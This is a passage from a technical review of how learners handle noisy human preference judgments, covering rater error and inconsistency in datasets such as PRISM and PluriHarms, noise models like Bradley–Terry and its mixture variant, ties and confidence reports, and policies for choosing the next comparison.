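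| Always picks the second option | 0% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the longer reply | 100% | Only those where the longer is worse | 100% | 0% |

The last rater gets perfect marks on three of the four checks.

### Choice blindness

Wu's experiment suggests that raters asked to correct their own answers would miss many of the mistakes. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 comparisons of chatbot replies from a public dataset. After some of the choices, Wu showed them the chosen reply on a new page and asked for a reason. For four of the 20, the page instead showed the rejected reply, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

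Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants never did. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness. One participant had picked a reply that mentioned the planet Venus when explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some of the 91% who said nothing were not fooled. In 69 cases the reason matched the reply that the person had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. Only 42 reasons, or 21%, drew on the swapped reply. Including responses to a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Wu argues that noticing a swap without reporting it makes no difference in practice, because companies record only the choice. But the swap came after the choice, so the recorded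 answer would still have been the original one. The experiment tests whether people notice that an answer attributed to them isn't theirs, not how many of their answers were wrong. Wu also points out that professional annotation tools often keep both replies on screen, which could make a swap easier to notice.

### Inconsistent scores in two large datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded preferences are not real preferences. They searched two datasets for people who had scored nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, 1,500 people talked to chatbots and scored the replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

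By that definition, 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in the paper's main analysis, but 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) were in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold. None of these percentages is an error rate, because many of the paired items deserved different scores. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs of scores were for requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to differ in harm. In PRISM, 135 of the inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies.

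In the 44 clearest cases of inconsistency, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same model's identical reply to the same prompt. One person scored a chatbot's answer to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion, 14 to opinions made up on the spot, and four to confusion or inattention. They thought only one reflected a real but unsettled view. Because they selected these cases for their large differences, the 44 are useful as examples of inconsistency but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

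PluriHarms has three pairs of requests that ask for the same thing in different words, and raters' scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. In the pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average barely changed (48 against 49), so the shifts mostly cancelled out. In the pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, a similar share of raters (24%) changed their score by that much, and the average dropped from 80 to 65. More raters would have helped with the app pair, but with the reactor pair they would only have made the average for each wording more precise.

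Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, which changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. However, the consistency measure doesn't use repeated questions. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random selections of that person's scores. It can therefore rate someone who scores every privacy request as harmful as more consistent than someone who separates serious privacy requests from trivial ones. The filter may have removed some careful raters along with the careless ones, which weakens the evidence that inconsistent raters distort the results. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

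Screening people in advance would not help much either. Demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in this measure, and inconsistency persisted among raters who had passed attention checks.

### How much disagreement is error?

Other researchers think most disagreement is legitimate. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, reserve the word "error" for answers given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface. They call all other disagreement human label variation and think datasets should preserve it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if it hides a true answer, and as signal if the task asks people to draw on their own beliefs.

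*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found conflicting preferences on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in a similar dataset, HelpSteer2. People strongly preferred opposite replies in 11% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the conflicting cases and coded the likely causes, often more than one per case. They concluded that matters of taste or unclear prompts played a part in over 75% of disagreements. The most common cause was length, coded in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors were coded in 14% and 24%, respectively.

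Xu and colleagues conclude from this that raters' mistakes account for less than a quarter of disagreements. But Zhang's error category covers mistakes in the replies, such as invented facts, which raters may overlook or weigh differently. The scheme has no code for a rater who misread the question or clicked the wrong button. The coders also inferred causes from the texts, and because two replies nearly always differ in length or format, an explanation based on taste is usually easy to find. Agreement among the coders was only moderate.

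The opposing estimates partly reflect where each group started. Zhang and colleagues began with people who disagreed with each other and found differences in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues began with people who disagreed with themselves, where differences between people cannot be the explanation, and found missing or unstable opinions. Measuring both kinds of disagreement on the same comparisons would go a long way towards settling the matter. Let a be the rate at which people agree with their own earlier answers, b the rate at which two people agree, and d the share of comparisons on which two people's settled choices differ. If errors are random, then

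$$b = (1-d)\,a + d\,(1-a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{a-b}{2a-1}$$

The 63% agreement on helpful and harmless replies implies that two people's settled choices differ on 30% of comparisons if people agree with themselves 82% of the time, but on only 14% if they agree with themselves 68% of the time, as in the three-day retest. Wu infers an error rate of 10–15% from the same 63%. Two people with a shared standard and that error rate would agree about 75–82% of the time, so Wu's estimate is consistent with the 63% only if settled differences account for much of the remaining disagreement.

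Even d is an upper limit on legitimate difference, because it includes comparisons on which one person is reliably wrong and comparisons on which people understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater would give the same answer again on a retest, and the remedy is a clearer question. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) similarly traces disagreement to the material and the task as well as to the people.

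The datasets in this dispute don't allow the calculation. MultiPref has several raters for each comparison, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets rarely include repeat judgments of a comparison by the same person. PRISM has some repeats, but only one person rated each conversation.

### Tired or distressed raters

The rater errors discussed so far have a fixed rate or a fixed cause. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that errors may also depend on the rater's condition, because sustained stress could change which replies a rater favours. People who rate chatbot replies for a living sometimes work under strain, and may also review violent or abusive material for the same employer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give five testable predictions and a plan for an audit, but no data. They acknowledge that most public evidence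 of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing replies.

They argue that a lasting shift in raters' judgement in one direction matters because averaging doesn't remove it. If each rater has good and bad days at random, and the effects centre on the rater's usual judgement, they behave like random error and fade as answers accumulate. But suppose rested raters prefer reply A to reply B 55% of the time and distressed raters 40%. If half the answers come from distressed raters, A wins 47.5% of the time, and collecting more answers only makes the wrong result look more certain. This holds even if the raters never influence one another.

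Evidence on ordinary fatigue is limited. Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in average scores over 20 trials, although people got faster. But average scores can stay level while errors increase in both directions. At the average pace, sessions took roughly 26 minutes for text and 45 for audio, and the researchers had screened out distressing content, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of a full working day or about distress.

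A direct test of whether conditions affect people's judgments would have the same people repeat comparisons in different conditions, for example at the start and end of a shift, or before and after several hours of reviewing abusive material. Measuring agreement between colleagues would not reveal a change in judgment that they all share, and neither would retesting them under the same conditions.

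## Deciding how much each answer counts and when to ask again

A learner uses an estimated error rate through its answer model, which determines how far each answer shifts the odds between two hypotheses.

### Three answer models

The Bradley–Terry model often includes a noise scale β, so that P(A over B) = σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in value and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. A large β describes a rater who notices small differences, and β = 0 describes one who guesses at random. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every value, so β matters only when something else, such as a prior, fixes the scale of the values. The model fits raters who make their mistakes when the two options are close in value.

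A constant error rate fits mistakes unrelated to how close the options are, such as pressing the wrong button, but it overstates the evidence from close pairs. Suppose a rater picks the better of two nearly equal options 55% of the time, and the learner assumes an error rate of 10%. If ten answers split six to four, the learner puts the odds that the option chosen six times is better at 81 to 1, when they should be about 1.5 to 1.

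The third model combines the two:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

This model describes a rater who answers a fraction 2ε of comparisons by coin toss and follows Bradley–Terry on the rest. Half the coin tosses give the right answer, so the rater still errs at rate ε on even the most obvious pairs. The table shows how much one answer shifts the odds between two hypotheses that have the same size of difference between the options but differ on which option is better.

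| Difference under the two hypotheses | Bradley–Terry | Constant error rate, 10% | Mixture, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 or −0.5 | 1.6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| +1 or −1 | 2.7 | 9 | 2.2 |
| +3 or −3 | 20 | 9 | 6.2 |
| +6 or −6 | 403 | 9 | 8.8 |
| +10 or −10 | 22,026 | 9 | 9.0 |

The mixture behaves much like Bradley–Terry on close pairs and like a model with a constant error rate on obvious ones. It limits the effect of a mistake because no single answer can shift the odds by more than a factor of (1 − ε)/ε. Suppose two hypotheses predict score differences of +6 and −6 on one pair, and of +1 and −1 on several others, and the rater answers the first pair incorrectly. Offsetting that mistake takes six correct answers on the other pairs under Bradley–Terry, but three under the mixture.

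Slips also distort the size of the differences that Bradley–Terry infers. If a rater with ε = 0.1 answers many comparisons of a pair whose true difference is 6, about 10% of the answers are wrong, and Bradley–Terry fits a difference of 2.2. For a true difference of 1, it fits 0.8. The order is still right, but an advantage six times as large looks less than three times as large, so the learner would misjudge trade-offs between large and small advantages.

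The protection requires few extra answers if raters never slip. To go from even odds to 99.9% confidence on the ±6 pair, a learner needs two right answers under Bradley–Terry and four under the mixture. But the mixture is harder to fit, because a program that improves its estimates step by step can stop at any of several sets of values, including ones that aren't the best fit.

Planted comparisons with obvious answers measure ε almost directly. Twelve of Broukhim and colleagues' 106 participants failed one, which suggests an ε of about 0.11 for the group. But everyone could be slipping 11% of the time, or 23% of people could always be guessing. With enough planted pairs per person, a learner could estimate a separate ε for each rater. Someone who always guesses would get an ε of 0.5, so their answers would leave the odds unchanged.

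None of the three models describes a rater who favors longer replies, since those errors depend on something other than the difference in value.

### Guessing the error rate too low or too high

If the error rate is constant and all hypotheses start out equally probable, the leading hypothesis is the one that agrees with the most answers so far, whatever error rate below one half the learner assumes. But the assumed rate does affect the learner's confidence, and therefore when it stops and what it asks next.

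Suppose a rater errs 20% of the time, independently, and the learner repeats one comparison until it is at least 95% sure of the result:

| Assumed error rate | Lead needed to stop | Average number of answers | How often the result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 10% | 2 | 2.9 | 94% |
| 20% (correct) | 3 | 4.8 | 98% |
| 35% | 5 | 8.3 | 99.9% |

A learner that assumes too little noise in the answers will be less accurate, while assuming too much means it needs more answers. Overestimating the noise is usually the less serious mistake, but in a session of 30 comparisons the extra answers may not be available, and the learner then ends close to its prior.

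The guarantee that Nowak proves for weighted search, which lowers the weight of hypotheses that disagree with an answer instead of deleting them, is similarly lopsided. Let α be the true error rate and β now the assumed one, and take a rival hypothesis that disagrees with the truth about every question. On average, each answer multiplies the odds against the truth by

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} + \alpha\,\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}$$

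With α = 0.2, this factor is 1.89 for β = 0.1, 1 for β = 0.2 and 0.81 for β = 0.3. The proof of rapid convergence needs a factor below 1, so β has to exceed the true error rate. A learner with β = 0.1 would still usually find the truth in this example, because the high average comes from rare runs of wrong answers. The factor reaches its minimum of 0.8 at β = 1/3, so the bound is best when the assumed error rate is well above the true one.

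### Options that are harder to judge

A chemist may compare familiar small molecules reliably but hesitate over an unfamiliar family of chemicals. Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski (2024), in *Anchor-Based Heteroscedastic Noise for Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, use this example to argue that each option should have its own noise level. In the Gaussian version of their model,

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

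where s² is the variance of the rater's impression of an option. The answers alone provide little information about s. If a rater picks A 60% of the time, the cause may be a small difference between two familiar molecules or a large one between two unfamiliar ones. Before the comparisons start, the program therefore asks the user for anchors, examples that they expect to judge reliably. It measures how densely the anchors cluster around each option and sets s² = a·e^(−q), where q is that density and a is the overall noise level.

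With a = 1, an option far from every anchor has a variance of 1, and one where q = 2 has a variance of 0.14. If the true difference in value is 1, the error rate is 24% for two options far from the anchors and 2.7% for two at q = 2. An answer shifts the odds that the difference is +1 rather than −1 by a factor of 3.2 for the pair far from the anchors, compared with 36 for the pair at q = 2.

Sinaga and colleagues also give a logistic version, which divides each option's value by its own noise level before comparing the results. If two options both have a value of 1, but the familiar one has a noise level of 0.5 and the other has a noise level of 1, the formula predicts that the rater will pick the familiar one 73% of the time, although neither is better. If both values are −1, it predicts 27%. The Gaussian version gives 50% in both cases.

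In the experiments, simulated raters compared points on mathematical test functions, 100 kinds of sushi and 85 candies. The food benchmarks used data on real people's preferences, with 13 representative kinds of sushi and 12 chocolate candies as anchors. Methods that accounted for noise generally did better than ordinary methods on the main measure, the value of the chosen option minus ten times its noise. On value alone, most of them beat ordinary methods on the candies but did only about as well on the sushi. The main measure favors noise-aware methods because it penalizes the estimated noise they are designed to avoid. The methods also differed in how they chose pairs, including whether they preferred pairs that are easy to answer, so the results do not show how much the weighting of answers contributed. The tests have not yet shown that real users can pick good anchors.

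### Asking the same comparison again

A learner can repeat a comparison and take the majority answer instead of giving an unreliable answer less weight. If errors are independent, a majority of five cuts an error rate of 20% to 5.8%, but a rate of 40% only to 31.7%. Repetition is therefore least effective on close pairs, where errors are most common.

Asking the same rater again can't remove errors that the rater would repeat. For the rater in the retest example who is always wrong on 20% of pairs, using the majority of five answers per pair instead of a single answer reduces the overall error rate only from 28% to 20.7%. Asking five different people would help more, unless they share the same misconception.

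A majority vote also discards information. At an error rate of 20%, a five-to-nothing result favors the winner by 1,024 to 1 and a three-to-two result by only 4 to 1, but a majority vote counts each as one win. A learner with an answer model can record all five answers and weight each result properly.

### Why spreading questions out usually costs less

Nowak analyses what happens when a learner adds repetition to strict binary search. The learner asks each question R times and deletes the hypotheses that disagree with the majority. If the search would take n₀ questions without errors, and no question has an error rate above α, then

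$$P(\text{right hypothesis}) \ge 1 - n_0\, e^{-R\left(\frac{1}{2}-\alpha\right)^2}$$

In the earlier search for one hypothesis among 1,000, n₀ is 10 if each question halves the set. With α = 0.2 and a target of 95%, the bound gives 59 repeats of each question, or 590 answers in all. This is more than necessary, since an exact binomial calculation gives 15 repeats, or 150 answers.

Even 150 answers is more than the learner needs, because it keeps asking after the result is clear. If it repeats each question only until one answer leads by four, it needs about 66 answers on average and still meets the target. No method could average fewer than about 33, because at this error rate each answer carries at most 0.28 bits, and the search needs about 9.2 bits to be right 95% of the time.

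The remaining waste comes from having to get every majority right. One wrong majority eliminates the correct hypothesis, so the more questions there are, the more certain the learner has to be about each. Weighted search can recover from a wrong majority, so the learner can move on while still unsure and check the answers to different questions against one another.

Nowak's bound for weighted search grows as log(N/δ), where N is the number of hypotheses and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. In the example, it comes to about 200 answers under favorable conditions, compared with 590 for the repetition bound. When n₀ is about log N, the repetition bound grows as log N · log(log N/δ), and Nowak conjectures that no method based on repeated questions can avoid the extra logarithmic factor. If the learner does not know n₀ in advance, it must plan for the worst case, which raises the number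 of repeats per question from 59 to about 110.

Nowak's proof for weighted search requires that the learner can get from any question to any other in steps that each change only one hypothesis's answer (counting a hypothesis and its exact opposite as one). The version of the search used in the proof also sometimes picks at random between two neighboring questions. For both weighted search and repetition, the error rate α must stay below one half on every question the learner might ask, and the number of answers needed rises steeply as α approaches that limit. At α = 0.4, the repetition bound requires nine times as many answers as at α = 0.2.

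Spreading questions across different pairs also helps if raters misread particular pairs, because each misreading then affects one question instead of all its repeats. But this relies on the learner's assumptions about how options are related. In the exoskeleton study, comparing 16 with 10 centimetres can replace a repeat of 15 against 10 only because the program assumes that similar step lengths feel similar. If the options aren't related in a way the learner can use, or only one pair is left to decide, repeating the comparison may be the only way to learn more. Some repeats are also useful for checking whether the rater answers consistently.

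### "About equal" and "I can't decide"

A forced choice between two equally good options doesn't show that they are equal. Suppose the learner thinks that options A and B are either tied or differ by 3, but has no idea which option would be the better one. Under Bradley–Terry, the first answer has a 50% chance of being A in both cases, so it gives no evidence about whether there is a tie.

An "about equal" button changes this. In a model that the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, the rater picks A with probability σ(Δ − δ), picks B with probability σ(−Δ − δ), and otherwise answers "about equal". The constant δ sets how large a difference the rater needs before choosing. With δ = 1, the chance of an "about equal" answer is 46% when Δ = 0, 10% when Δ = 3 and 0.6% when Δ = 6. One such answer therefore multiplies the odds of Δ = 0 against Δ = 3 by about 4.6.

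Raters may also hesitate when a choice matters a great deal. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference, where nothing the person cares about favors either option much, from conflict, where strong reasons pull in opposite directions. Let w be the weight a person gives each feature of the options and d the difference between the options on that feature. Then

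$$r = \sum_j w_j\,|d_j|, \qquad k = \sum_j w_j\,d_j$$

The total strength of the reasons is r, and k is what remains after opposing reasons cancel. The person is indifferent if r is below a threshold, and conflicted if r is above it but |k| is less than a set fraction of r. Flanigan and Si set both thresholds to 0.25 in their first experiment. Suppose a person is choosing who should receive a kidney and weighs two features equally. Differences of 0.8 and −0.7 give r = 0.75 and k = 0.05, so the person is conflicted. Differences of 0.1 and −0.05 give r = 0.075 and k = 0.025, so the person is indifferent. Bradley–Terry uses only k, so it treats the two cases as nearly the same.

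In that experiment, simulated raters had to choose even when undecided, while the learner assumed their answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. Each rater had fixed weights for five features, and the learner used its estimate of those weights to pick among five candidates. The table shows how much value its picks lost, averaged over 40 raters. The average loss is a share of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates. The worst case is the largest loss on any one decision, as a share of the largest possible difference.

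| How the undecided rater chose | Average loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| By the most important feature that favored either option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Whichever candidate was more like the rater | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers did little harm to typical decisions because the estimated weights still pointed in roughly the right direction. The weights were less accurate, with errors of 14–24% of the maximum possible. When raters fell back on their most important feature, the learner overrated that feature in 38 of 40 runs. These errors would be acceptable if the learner only had to choose well in ordinary cases, but not if someone wanted to read the weights as a statement of a person's values.

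A second experiment allowed raters to report that they were undecided. At thresholds of 0.4, the results were:

| Learner | Average loss after 25 questions | Error in weights after 100 questions (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses reports of indecision | 0.03% | 0.014 |
| Forces choices, and raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly | 1.2% | 0.16 |
| Drops undecided answers | 1.8% | 0.34 |

The learner that used the "undecided" reports even beat the one whose raters fitted its assumptions perfectly. An "undecided" answer narrows down the weights much more than a choice does, because it means that they come close to balancing the two options, while a choice shows only which option they favor. Dropping undecided answers leaves a biased sample, so the learner may never reach the right weights however many answers it gets. Whether raters distinguished conflict from indifference made almost no difference,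 so one extra button would probably be enough. However, forced choices worked better when the thresholds were so high that raters were undecided about most pairs.

These gains depend on simulated raters who report indecision almost exactly as the learner's model assumes. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision too often to save effort, and that the benefit could be smaller if the learner did not choose its own questions.

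Their evidence from real people is about whether indecision is common. They examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three comparisons about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen people showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight did so on at least two comparisons. But the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common when people think aloud, so some of the 18 may have had a clear preference. Flanigan and Si also cite earlier kidney-allocation experiments in which participants often chose an "undecided" option.

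### Confidence and strength of preference

Raters who do choose can also report how sure they are. In *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025) offer four levels, from "very confident" to "very uncertain", and give each its own noise scale u in the formula P(A over B) = Φ(Δ/u), where Δ is the true difference between A and B. An answer favoring A multiplies the odds that Δ is +1 rather than −1 by 43 if u = 0.5, but by only 2.2 if u = 2. A calibration step sets the scales for each user, because people may use the labels differently. Peng and colleagues report more accurate predictions than three other methods on simulated tasks, and better ratings from users.

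This formula uses only part of what the rater reports. Someone who is "very uncertain" presumably finds the options similar, but the formula only gives the answer less weight, and it still makes a large difference in favor of the chosen option more probable than a small one. A model that treated "very uncertain" as an answer in its own right, like "about equal", would move the two options' values closer together.

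The weights should also reflect how reliable confident answers are. In the three-day retest of chatbot comparisons, the implied error rates were 29% for slight preferences and 15% for strong ones. At those rates, a slight preference would shift the odds by a factor of 2.4 and a strong one by a factor of 5.7. The sample was small, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a strong preference deserves perhaps twice the weight of a slight one, measured by its effect on the log odds.

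A slider lets the rater answer on a continuous scale between two options. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) proves that, without noise, the worst-case error after a set of slider answers is never higher than after plain comparisons of the same pairs. Any hypothesis that predicts the exact slider position also predicts which option wins, so a slider answer rules out every hypothesis that a plain comparison would, and sometimes more. This argument doesn't hold with noise, because a rater can prefer the right option and still misplace the slider.

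### Asking for the reason

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which of two simulated car journeys they preferred and then which feature was most responsible. The program described driving by seven features, including speed and distance to other cars. It assumed that the rater names feature f with probability

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta w_f |d_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta w_i |d_i|}}$$

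where w is the weight of a feature and d the difference between the journeys on it. If only two of the seven features differ, contributing 1.0 and 0.2 to the preference, a rater with β = 2.5 names the larger one 65% of the time and one of the five that do not differ 27% of the time. With seven features to choose from, the reason can carry up to 2.8 bits, compared with 1 bit for the comparison itself.

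With simulated raters, the program learned the weights faster when it also asked for reasons, whether the answers were perfect or noisy. Basu and colleagues then varied how accurately the raters named features, while keeping the comparisons free of errors and having the program always assume β = 2.5. When raters named features at random, the program did about as well as with comparisons alone. At best, it did nearly as well as with perfect answers. They had estimated the real value of β at 3.8 in a pilot study, so the program assumed more noise than it needed to, but this did little harm.

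Basu and colleagues also let simulated raters skip the question about features by answering "I don't know". For one set of true weights, this raised the probability that the learner gave to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8 after 40 queries. When the program took possible skips into account in choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.23. They suspect that their model of skipping fits poorly with their rule for choosing questions. The learner also ignored the information in skips. In their model, a rater skips when all the features contribute about equally, so a skip is evidence about the weights, much like the reports of indecision in Flanigan and Si's experiment.

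The pilot, with a few real users, suggested that asking for a reason might also improve the comparisons. The estimated noise scale β for comparisons was 1.6 when people only compared journeys and 5.65 when they also named a feature. When two journeys differ in value by 1, these correspond to error rates of 17% and 0.4%. But when the program asked for reasons, it favored pairs of journeys that differed in only a few features, which were probably easier to compare.

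In the main study, ten students with driving experience answered 20 queries of each kind, and the program learned one driving style from each set. In new traffic situations, the students chose the style learned with reasons 74% of the time. They also rated it higher for matching what they wanted and for balancing safety with efficiency. The group was small, and the two methods did not require equal effort, since 20 queries with reasons involve up to 40 answers. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of the rater's time.

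## Choosing the next comparison by what the learner does not know

Suppose a learner has five exoskeleton gaits to choose from, A to E, and has already narrowed down how much the user values each. It knows that A and B are both worth 3. C is worth either 5.2 or 0.8, and the learner considers these equally likely. One of D and E is worth −1 and the other −5, but the learner doesn't know which and considers both orders equally likely. It assumes that the user's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. It can ask about any of ten pairs next.

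The learner predicts a 50% chance of either answer for both A against B and A against C, but the comparisons differ in expected information gain, the measure Li and colleagues used to choose exoskeleton trials. Every hypothesis gives A a 50% chance of beating B, so the gain from that comparison is 0 bits. For A against C, half the hypotheses give C a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%. Knowing which half is right would cut the entropy of the answer from 1 bit to 0.469, so the gain is 0.531 bits. Noise reduces the gain quickly. If noisier answers changed the two probabilities to 70% and 30%, the gain would be 0.119 bits, less than a quarter as much.

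A learner that only looks for unpredictable answers can't tell A–B from A–C. As answers come in, its predictions for most pairs move away from 50%, and the pairs that stay there are the real near-ties. The learner therefore asks more and more questions about near-ties, which are mostly wasted if it is looking for the best gait.

### How each policy picks a pair

The simplest policy picks two options at random. Among the five gaits, this yields 0.21 bits per question on average, and one question in five compares C with A or B, the comparisons the learner needs to find the best gait. The advantage of random choice is that a wrong answer can't affect which questions follow, because the choice doesn't depend on the learner's beliefs.

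Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50/50. If v̂ᵢ is the learner's current estimate of option i's value, this is the pair with the smallest |v̂ᵢ − v̂ⱼ|.

To maximise information gain, a program has to average over every possible set of values, which is rarely practical, so it works with a sample. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a standard approximation. The program draws M sets of values w from the posterior and works out the probability of each answer a under each set. For every candidate pair it then computes

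$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{a}\sum_{w} P(a \mid w)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a \mid w)}{\bar P(a)}$$

where P̄(a) is the average of P(a | w) over the sample. If every set of values gives the same prediction, each logarithm is zero and so is the gain. Among the five gaits, D against E scores highest, at 0.870 bits, although nobody is going to wear either. A learner that only wants the best gait can compute the gain about which gait is best, instead of the gain about all the values. D against E then scores 0, while A against C still scores 0.531.

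Double Thompson sampling is the policy of the fourth learner in the three-option example, which drew each option according to its probability of being best and redrew both if they were the same. The chance of comparing i with j is then proportional to

$$P(i \text{ is best}) \times P(j \text{ is best})$$

so D and E never come up.

Optimistic policies judge each option by the highest value it could plausibly have. One version ranks options by v̂ᵢ + c·sᵢ, where s is the standard deviation of the learner's estimate and c sets how optimistic it is, and compares the top two. This can go wrong if two options are near-copies. If a sixth gait were certain to have the same value as C, the two would top the ranking together, and comparing them would teach the learner nothing. Versions for dueling bandits avoid estimating values and put an upper bound on the probability that i beats j:

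$$u_{ij} = \frac{\text{wins of } i \text{ over } j}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$

Here n is the number of times the learner has compared the pair, t is the number of comparisons so far and α is a constant. An option is a candidate for best when its bound against every rival is at least one half, and the learner compares a candidate with the rival that has the highest bound against it. With α = 0.6, an option that has lost all ten comparisons with one rival is not a candidate at t = 30. The bound rises slowly as t grows, so the option becomes a candidate again at t = 65, whereas a learner that used only the share of wins would never reconsider it.

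Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, ask about the pair where a wrong choice would cost the most. They work with robots that plan a path according to a set of weights, such as how much the user cares about speed or distance from other cars. Take two possible sets of weights, w and w′, and the best path for each. The score of that pair of paths is

$$P(w)\,P(w')\,\big[\,r(w, w') + r(w', w)\,\big]$$

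where r(w, w′) measures how bad the best path for w would be if w′ were the truth. The probabilities stop the learner from chasing disasters that it has nearly ruled out. If one set of weights has probability 0.45 and another 0.10, regret has to be 4.5 times as large to make up for the difference. D and E never appear under this policy either, because no hypothesis makes them the best.

D-optimal design comes from the statistics of planning experiments. It suits options with measurable features whose values are weighted sums of those features. Let z be the difference between the features of two options and p the predicted probability of one of the answers. The learner picks the next pair to maximise

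$$\det\Big(\sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^{\top}\Big)$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons, including the new one. The larger the determinant, the smaller the region in which the true weights plausibly lie. A new comparison multiplies it by 1 + p(1 − p)s², where s² is the learner's variance for the difference in value between the two options. Treating the five gaits' values as the weights, A against B multiplies the determinant by 1, A against C by 2.2, and D against E by 5. The related G-optimal design aims to reduce the largest remaining uncertainty, so a greedy version asks about the pair with the largest s.

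Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both designs look at how uncertain a difference is and ignore how far it is from zero. If the learner estimates a difference of 3, give or take 2, it already knows which option is better. A difference of 0.2, give or take 0.8, could still go either way. Their rule therefore picks the pair with the largest

$$\text{margin of error} - |\hat v_i - \hat v_j|$$

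which is −1 for the first of these estimates and 0.6 for the difference of 0.2.

### Finding the best option or estimating them all

The table shows which of the ten pairs each policy would pick, and the goal it serves.

| Policy | Choice among the five gaits | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Any pair | All values |
| Closest to 50/50 | A–B, A–C, B–C or D–E, all tied | Order of every pair |
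| Information gain about all values | D–E | All values |
| Information gain about the best option | A–C or B–C | Best option |
| Double Thompson sampling | C with A or B (80%), A–B (20%) | Best option |
| Optimistic choice (c = 1) | C with A or B | Best option |
| Maximum regret | C with A or B | Best option |
| D-optimal design | D–E | All values |
| Margin of error minus estimated difference | D–E | Order of every pair |

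Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair of responses correctly, because a reward model can identify the best of three responses and still misorder the other two. Near-ties then need the most questions. In one of their examples, an answer about one pair gives no information about the others. If the two responses differ in reward by 1 in 99 pairs and by 0.1 in one pair, a policy that spreads its questions evenly needs on the order of 10,000 answers, while theirs needs on the order of 200 (ignoring constants and logarithms). Their policy needs fewer because it stops asking about the 99 easy pairs once their order is settled.

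This argument assumes that no two options are exactly equal. No number of answers can settle an exact tie, so once every other pair is settled, the policy would keep selecting the tied pair until the budget ran out. A learner meant to order every pair therefore also needs a threshold below which it ignores differences.

### Maximum regret against information gain

Wilde and colleagues compared their policy with one that picks the pair that is most informative about the weights. Simulated users chose between two paths ten times per session, with 200 sessions per task. The first task was driving on a three-lane road, described by four features. The second used the same road with more features. In the third, a mobile robot crossed a space with 18 areas that the user wanted it to visit or avoid. The percentages below are the average probability that the user picked the better path according to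 their own weights.

| Task | Maximum regret | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 94% | 84% |
| Driving, more features | 96% | 92% |
| Mobile robot | 99% | 99% |

Maximum regret selects paths that differ a lot in cost, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes on bigger differences, so its more reliable answers follow almost directly from the set-up. The policy's results don't fit the explanation that they came from this greater reliability. On the simple driving task, where the difference in reliability was largest, the two policies ended with equally good paths. With the mobile robot, where both policies got equally reliable answers, maximum regret found the best path in nearly every session after five questions. After eight questions, the path learned by information gain still cost about 15% more than the best one on average, although at least half the sessions had found the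 best path.

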